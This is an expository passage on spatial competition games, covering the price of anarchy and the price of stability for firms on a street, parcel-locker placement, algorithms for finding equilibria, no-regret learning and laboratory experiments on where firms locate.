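The crowding weight α runs from 0, which gives the ordinary street model, to 1, where consumers look only for the shortest queue. Unlike in the popularity model, each set of locations leads to only one set of market shares, because if a firm gained a few extra customers, its queue would grow and some of them would leave.

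Two firms both locate at the centre, as on the ordinary street, and for α below 1 this is the only equilibrium. Measured by consumers' total cost, including queues, both ratios are

(2 + 2α)/(1 + 3α).

This falls from 2 at α = 0 to 1.2 at α = 1/2 and 1 at α = 1.

Kohlberg claimed that no equilibrium exists for more than two firms, but Feldotto and colleagues report that Peters, Schröder and Vermeulen refuted this in 2018. Four or six firms have a unique equilibrium, but only if consumers care much more about queues than about distance. Only two firms share a point in these equilibria. Three and five firms have no equilibrium for any crowding weight α strictly between 0 and 1. Peters and co-authors conjecture that a unique equilibrium exists for every even number of firms once α is high enough. At α = 1, every layout is an equilibrium because location no longer matters.

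Neither ratio exists for most of the range, so Feldotto and colleagues look for layouts in which moving multiplies a firm's market share by at most ρ. For three firms on the ordinary street, the lowest possible ρ is (1 + √17)/4, or about 1.28. Placing the firms at 0.28, 0.5 and 0.72 achieves this. An end firm could raise its share from 0.39 to almost 0.5 by moving next to the middle firm, and the middle firm could raise its share from 0.22 to almost 0.28 by moving just outside an end firm. For any crowding weight, three firms have a layout in which ρ is no higher than (1 + √17)/4.

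With more firms, a layout of evenly spaced pairs is nearly stable at any crowding weight. This layout, with one firm left single if the number is odd, is the worst equilibrium for consumers on the ordinary street. Feldotto and colleagues prove that with four to ten firms, no firm could raise its share by more than about 9 per cent by moving. In their simulations with up to 100 firms, the largest possible gain settles at about 8 per cent and occurs near α = 0.55. The planner's evenly spaced layout is much less stable, because its outermost firms could gain almost 50 per cent by moving when the crowding weight is low.

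With an even number of firms, consumers' total cost in the paired layout is again (2 + 2α)/(1 + 3α) times the optimum, or about 1.17 times at α = 0.55. Every firm has a share of 1/n in both layouts, so the queues are equally long. Consumers travel twice as far in the paired layout, but travel becomes a smaller part of their cost as α rises, so the ratio falls. Other nearly stable layouts could be better or worse for consumers.

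### Choosing between a parcel locker and home delivery

The models above give consumers a fixed rule, but real choices also depend on factors researchers cannot observe. *Collection points placement in urban delivery* (Mercurio, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) studies two delivery companies that decide where to put parcel lockers. It uses a multinomial logit model, in which a customer's chance of choosing an option is proportional to that option's weight. The planner wants as many people as possible to use the lockers.

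In the simplest case there are two districts, and each company opens one locker. Home delivery has a weight of 1, a locker in the customer's own district has a weight of u, and one in the other district has a lower weight of v. The larger district has θ times as many customers as the smaller one. The companies both choose the larger district if

θ > (1 + 2u)(1 + v) / ((1 + u)(1 + 2v)),

and separate districts if θ is lower than this. A planner would put both lockers in the larger district only if

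θ > (1 + 2u)/(1 + 2v),

which is a higher threshold. Between the two, the companies crowd together when they should spread out.

Suppose that u is 4, v is 1/4 and the districts have 2,000 and 1,000 customers. The companies share the larger district here, as they do whenever it has more than 1.5 times as many customers as the smaller one. The planner would put both lockers there only if it had more than 6 times as many. When the companies share the larger district, the lockers attract 8/9 of its customers and a third of those in the smaller district, about 2,111 in all. With one locker in each district, about 2,429 people would use them. But a company that moved to the smaller district would see its expected number of users fall from 1,056 to 857, even though the total would rise. The price of stability is 2,429/2,111, or about 1.15.

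Mercurio and colleagues prove that the price of stability in the two-district case is below 3/2 but can come arbitrarily close to it. The ratio is highest when nearly everyone would use a locker in their own district, almost nobody would travel to the other, and the larger district has just over twice as many customers. Two lockers in the larger district then serve about two-thirds of all customers, whereas one locker in each district would serve nearly everyone.

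The price of anarchy equals the price of stability except when θ equals the companies' threshold, where sharing a district and separating are both equilibria. Mercurio and colleagues state that both kinds of equilibrium attract the same number of users, but their formulas give different totals. With u = 4, v = 1/4 and districts of 1,500 and 1,000 customers, lockers in separate districts attract about 2,024 users, and lockers in the same district attract about 1,667. The price of stability is therefore 1 and the price of anarchy is about 1.21.

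These results assume that customers like both companies equally. If one is more attractive, there may be no equilibrium. In one example with two equally large districts, the more attractive company wants to be in the same district as its rival, but the rival wants to be in the other one.

The losses are smaller in a case study of central Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, with 220 districts and 28 possible locker sites. Mercurio and colleagues tested 288 combinations of customer preferences and numbers of lockers. The best equilibrium matched the planner's choice in 143 of them and lost more than 5 per cent of users in only 16. The loss was always below 10 per cent, so the price of stability was never above about 1.11. The study assumed the preferences rather than estimating them from customers' behaviour. Making lockers more attractive increased their use but did not always bring the companies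 closer to the planner's choice. With two lockers per company and customers who strongly disliked travelling, the loss rose to 8 per cent as interest in lockers grew.

### Which changes remove multiplicity

Random travel tolerance and frequent road breaks rule out multiple equilibria, because each additional stretch of the gap between a firm and its neighbour then adds less to the firm's earnings than the one before. Every firm therefore has a single best point between its neighbours, so there is at most one equilibrium layout and the price of anarchy and price of stability cannot differ. Games with four and six firms have also had a single equilibrium when consumers avoid crowds, but only when the crowding weight is high.

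Even with a fixed reach and only one possible break, there can be several equilibria, because some firms can move without gain or loss. With a width of 0.4 and firms at 0.2 and 0.8, a third firm earns 0.3 anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. All of these equilibria serve everyone, so they do not by themselves make the price of anarchy differ from the price of stability. The two ratios differ at this width because another equilibrium leaves a tenth of consumers unserved. With more than three firms whose widths add up to more than 2, every equilibrium serves everyone, so both ratios are 1.

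## Do the ratios predict where firms will locate?

The price of anarchy and the price of stability do not predict whether firms will reach an equilibrium, or which one. With six firms on the street, the two ratios imply only that consumers travel between 1.5 and 2 times the optimal distance if the firms are in equilibrium. Firms may not reach an equilibrium even when there is only one. In laboratory experiments with four firms, where the equilibrium is unique, players moved toward it under some rules but not others.

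### Finding an equilibrium

Firms are unlikely to settle at an equilibrium that nobody can find. When consumers are evenly spread, finding one is not a problem because the equilibrium conditions describe every equilibrium directly. For other populations, Bhaskar and Pyne give algorithms for three cases.

In the first case, firms choose from a finite list of sites. The algorithm works from right to left and considers three neighbouring firms at a time. For each way of placing these three, it records whether the firms further right can all stand at the best point between their neighbours. It also records the lowest share any of them earns and the highest share a newcomer could get. This is enough because a firm's share depends only on its two neighbours.

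The algorithm takes at most on the order of m × n¹² steps for m firms and n sites. With ten firms and 100 sites, that bound is 10²⁵, but there are only about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten sites out of 100, so checking them all would take fewer steps than the bound allows. With 50 firms, the bound is about 5 × 10²⁵, compared with 10²⁹ possible choices. The algorithm returns one equilibrium, not necessarily the best or the worst. However, the travel within each gap depends only on the firms at its ends, so the same method could also track the lowest and highest travel cost and calculate both ratios.

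In the second case, firms can locate anywhere but consumers live at a finite number of points, such as villages at whole-number distances. Bhaskar and Pyne prove that if an equilibrium exists, there is one in which every firm's location is a multiple of 1/2ᵐ, where m is the number of firms. They do this by sliding firms along the road until a further move would upset the equilibrium. Suppose there are equal villages at 0, 2 and 10, each with a firm. If the middle firm moves right past 4, it loses the village at 2 to the firm at 0, which is now closer. The point 4 is the reflection of the firm at 0 across the village at 2, and such reflections determine how far a firm can slide. The number of locations to check doubles with each extra firm, so the method is practical only for a few firms.

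When both firms and consumers can be anywhere, the algorithm finds only approximate equilibria. If there is a layout in which no firm can gain more than ε by moving, the algorithm finds one in which no firm can gain more than 4ε. No known algorithm is guaranteed to decide in finite time whether an exact equilibrium exists.

Bhaskar and Pyne show that a layout can meet Eaton and Lipsey's conditions for uneven populations without being an equilibrium. In their example, three towns hold 40, 20 and 40 per cent of consumers. Two firms stand in the middle of each outer town and one in the middle of the central town, and each serves 20 per cent of consumers. The central firm could move next to the left-hand pair, on the side facing the centre, and win half of that town and half of its former town, 30 per cent in all. Eaton and Lipsey's conditions compare each firm's share with what its rivals serve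 now, so they leave out the customers that the central firm frees by leaving. The layout fails Bhaskar and Pyne's test because the central firm is not at the best point between its neighbours.

### Ratios for nearly stable layouts

Where no exact equilibrium exists, one could calculate the ratios over all ε-equilibria, in which no firm can gain more than ε by moving. For three firms, Bhaskar and Pyne give a distribution of consumers that reaches the minimum ε of 1/12. The outer firms each earn 5/12 and the middle firm earns 2/12, and each of the three could gain 1/12 by moving. For the least favourable distributions, the smallest possible ε is 1/6, or 1/7 if firms may share a point.

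With evenly spread consumers, the smallest ε for three firms is 1/10. The firms divide the line into two end stretches, a and d, and two gaps between neighbors, b and c. An outer firm can gain b/2 or c/2 by moving next to the middle firm, so neither gap can exceed 2ε. The middle firm earns (b + c)/2, which is therefore at most 2ε. It could earn a or d by moving just outside an outer firm, so neither end stretch can exceed 3ε. The four lengths add up to 1, so 10ε is at least 1. Layouts in which firms share a point need an ε of at least 1/8.

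Only one layout is an approximate equilibrium at ε = 1/10, with firms at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Consumers travel 1.32 times the optimal distance, so both ratios are 1.32. If ε is 1/6, the planner's layout and the layout with all three firms at the centre also qualify, so the price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 3. A ratio over approximate equilibria therefore means little unless the tolerance is stated. A higher tolerance admits more layouts, so it can never lower the price of anarchy or raise the price of stability.

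The earlier proof of the bound of 2 extends to this case. Some firm earns 1/n or less, so in an ε-equilibrium no half-interval can be longer than 1/n + ε. The social cost is then at most (1/n + ε)/2, and

price of anarchy over ε-equilibria ≤ 2(1 + nε).

For three firms and an ε of 1/6, the bound is exactly 3. If no firm can gain more than a tenth of the average share, nε is 0.1 and the bound is 2.2. A small departure from equilibrium therefore weakens the guarantee only slightly when consumers are evenly spread.

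### Firms that choose at random

Another response to a missing equilibrium is to let firms randomise. In the equilibrium for three firms that Shaked calculated in 1982, each firm picks a point at random from the middle half of the street. The squared distance from an end to the nearest firm averages 0.15, and the squared gap between neighbours averages 0.025. The expected social cost is therefore

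2 × 0.15/2 + 2 × 0.025/4 = 0.1625,

or 1.95 times the optimum. The ratio on a particular day can be anything from 1.125, with firms at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, to 3.75, with all three at 1/4 or all three at 3/4.

For many firms, Osborne and Pitchik found that the random locations in a symmetric equilibrium come to resemble the distribution of consumers. If n firms scatter evenly and independently along the whole street, expected travel is

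2n(n + 3)/((n + 1)(n + 2))

times the optimum. This is 1.99 for 20 firms and approaches 2, the price of anarchy without randomising. Some gaps are much longer than others when firms scatter at random, and the long gaps cost consumers about as much as the pairing of firms in the worst pure equilibrium.

A firm that randomises in equilibrium does equally well at any of the points it might choose, so it has no direct reason to keep to the required probabilities. Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008) raise this objection in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* and add that firms may never reach any equilibrium. They therefore study what happens while firms keep moving.

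### Firms that keep moving

When firms choose locations again every day, a firm's regret is how much more it would have earned on average by always choosing the single location that turned out best. Blum and colleagues assume only that each firm's regret shrinks to zero over time, which simple learning rules can achieve. The price of total anarchy compares the optimum with the worst average outcome under this assumption. It is never below the price of anarchy, because firms that repeat an equilibrium every day have no regret.

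In Blum and colleagues' version of the location game, n sellers put souvenir stands on a network, and each tourist buys from the first stand on his or her route. Welfare in this game measures fairness among sellers instead of consumers' travel. It is the market share of the seller who sells least, which is at most 1/n. Blum and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy and the price of total anarchy are both (2n − 2)/n.

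In equilibrium, each seller earns at least 1/(2n − 2) of the market, because it could get that much by copying a rival. If it left, the other n − 1 sellers would share the whole market, so at least one of them would earn 1/(n − 1) or more, and copying that seller's location would earn at least half as much. For sellers who keep moving, Blum and colleagues show that copying a location drawn at random from all those the rivals have used would earn at least the same on average. Some fixed location must then do at least as well, and a seller without regret has earned at least what that location would have. This holds however the rivals behave, even if some of them act at random or out of spite.

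Fairness among sellers can conflict with short journeys for consumers. With six firms on the street, the worst equilibrium for consumers gives all firms equal market shares, so the fairness ratio is 1. In the best equilibrium for consumers, the ratio is 4/3.

An example from the same paper shows that sellers can have no regret and still keep moving. In a version with three sellers, two squares have 100 tourists each and a remote spot has one. The sellers rotate daily among the three sites, one at each, and average 67 sales a day. A seller who stayed in one square would have averaged 66.7, having it alone one day in three and sharing it on the other two. So no seller has any regret, although each day the one at the remote spot makes one sale and could have made 50 by moving to a square.

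Blum and colleagues do not consider travel, but a similar argument bounds it when consumers are evenly spread. Take a ring road of length 1. A consumer who travels a distance r would switch to a newcomer that landed within r of home, and these points make up 2r of the ring. A newcomer at a random point therefore expects a market share of twice the average journey. A firm that moves to a random point can expect at least this much, since its departure never shortens anyone's journey. If it has no regret, it has earned at least this much on average. The n shares add up to 1, so

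1 ≥ 2n × average journey.

The average journey is then at most 1/(2n), twice the optimum, even if the firms never reach an equilibrium. This is a useful inequality between firms' payoffs and consumers' costs on an evenly populated ring, although Fournier and Scarsini saw none for networks in general.

On the street, some of the points within r of a consumer may lie beyond the end, so the factor of 2 in the inequality falls to 3/2 and the bound on the ratio rises from 2 to 8/3. With two firms, the bound is still 2. A firm at 1/2 gets more than half the market whenever its rival is elsewhere, and the two firms cannot both average more than half, so firms without regret must spend nearly all their time close to the centre.

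Blum and colleagues prove that the factor of 2 also holds in Vetta's game, where welfare includes the firms' profits, when firms have no regret. Average welfare is then at least half the optimum. This guarantee still holds if players who behave arbitrarily join the game, provided the optimum is calculated for the original firms alone.

The result depends on how firms adjust. Blum and colleagues contrast it with work by Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta, in which players take turns making their best immediate move. In the wider class of valid utility games, such play can reduce welfare by a factor of at least n, the number of players. In their example, each player earns almost nothing on average, although it could guarantee itself a payoff of 1 every turn. This cannot happen in Vetta's facility game, because every profitable move there raises welfare, so with a finite number of sites the moves must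 end in an equilibrium.

### What players do in the laboratory

Experiments with two firms mostly support the prediction. Dix and Auerbach, in *Myopia in dynamic spatial games*, describe a 1993 study by Brown-Kruse and co-authors in which two players located near the centre when they could not communicate. When they could, they chose 1/4 and 3/4, the planner's layout, which also gave them the highest joint profit. On the ordinary street, their joint profit would be the same wherever they located, so this result requires a market in which distance reduces sales.

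With three firms, there is no pure equilibrium. According to Dix and Auerbach, Collins and Sherstyuk found in 2000 that three players varied their locations but avoided both the centre and the ends. This differs from the equilibrium for players who care only about their average payoff. The explanation offered is that people prefer less risky locations.

The four-firm case is a clearer test, because its only pure equilibrium has two firms at 1/4 and two at 3/4. In *The East End, the West End, and King's Cross* (2002), Huck, Müller and Vriend found that four players did not converge to it. Their choices formed three clusters, one near each equilibrium site and one at the midpoint. The midpoint cluster became more prominent over time. Huck and colleagues relate this to players choosing best replies, particularly when they were already close to the equilibrium.

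A paired firm can leave its partner without earning less, and the partner then wants to move too. Here, the firm that leaves can go to the midpoint and still earn 1/4.

These departures from equilibrium can help or harm consumers. In equilibrium, travel is twice the optimum. It falls to 1.5 times the optimum if the four firms occupy all three sites, but rises to 2.75 times if they occupy only 1/4 and 1/2.

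The timing of moves seems to affect whether players converge. In *Hotelling revisits the lab* (Kephart and Friedman, 2015), four players competed on the same street under two sets of rules. When all four chose at once in repeated rounds, they again failed to converge. When they could move at any moment in continuous time, their locations clearly converged toward the equilibrium. One possible reason is that players who choose at once respond to locations their rivals are about to leave, whereas in continuous time they can correct a move as soon as someone else reacts. The consumers, payoffs and equilibrium were the same in both treatments, so the two ratios were also the same and could not have predicted the difference.

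Dix and Auerbach tested how far ahead people think when they choose a location. In each of 18 sessions, five people competed on a 21-by-21 grid, with eight computer players fixed around the edge. Their situation resembled that of ride-hailing drivers waiting for passengers. The five took turns in random order and could move one square or stay put. They had software that calculated everyone's market area for any layout, and their pay depended on their average area over about an hour of play.

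Only 307 of the 2,178 decisions (14 per cent) suggested that a player was looking beyond the immediate gain. Most of the others were the best move available at that moment, and players earned more the more often they made such moves. Dix and Auerbach conclude that simulating short-sighted firms predicts locations better than calculating equilibria does. In their simulations, such firms ended up in fairly efficient layouts. However, a player who can move only one square at a time may stop where no nearby square is better, even if a distant one is, so the resulting layouts need not be the kind of equilibria used in the two ratios.

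These experiments have two to five human players. The ordinary street has many pure equilibria only with six or more firms, so none of the experiments tests which of many equilibria firms choose.

### When a worst-case bound is enough

A defender of the price of anarchy can reply that it is useful without a theory of which equilibrium firms choose. Suppose a council is deciding whether to regulate where shops open on an evenly populated street. A bound of 2 means that regulation could save consumers at most half of their travel, whichever equilibrium the shops are in. If the council considers even that saving too small to justify the trouble, it does not need to predict where the shops will open. The bounds for nearly stable layouts and for firms without regret strengthen this reply because they do not require an exact equilibrium.

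The reply is weaker when the bound is large. If consumers live mainly in two distant towns, a few firms may be in an equilibrium that is far from optimal or in one that is nearly optimal. With four firms, the only equilibrium may have a pair in each town, close to the best two sites, even though the general bound for uneven populations is infinite. The council then has to study the particular street.

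A worst-case bound is also not enough to compare markets. The best equilibrium with seven firms has a social cost of 1/20, and the worst with eight has a social cost of 1/16. Consumers could therefore travel 25 per cent further after an eighth shop opens, or less far, depending on which equilibria the firms reach. Predicting the effect of the new shop requires knowing how the firms choose among equilibria.

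This defence does not work for the price of stability, which is useful only if someone can lead firms to the best equilibrium and they stay there. The four-player experiments give some reason to doubt that this would happen, since players who chose simultaneously did not settle even when there was only one equilibrium.
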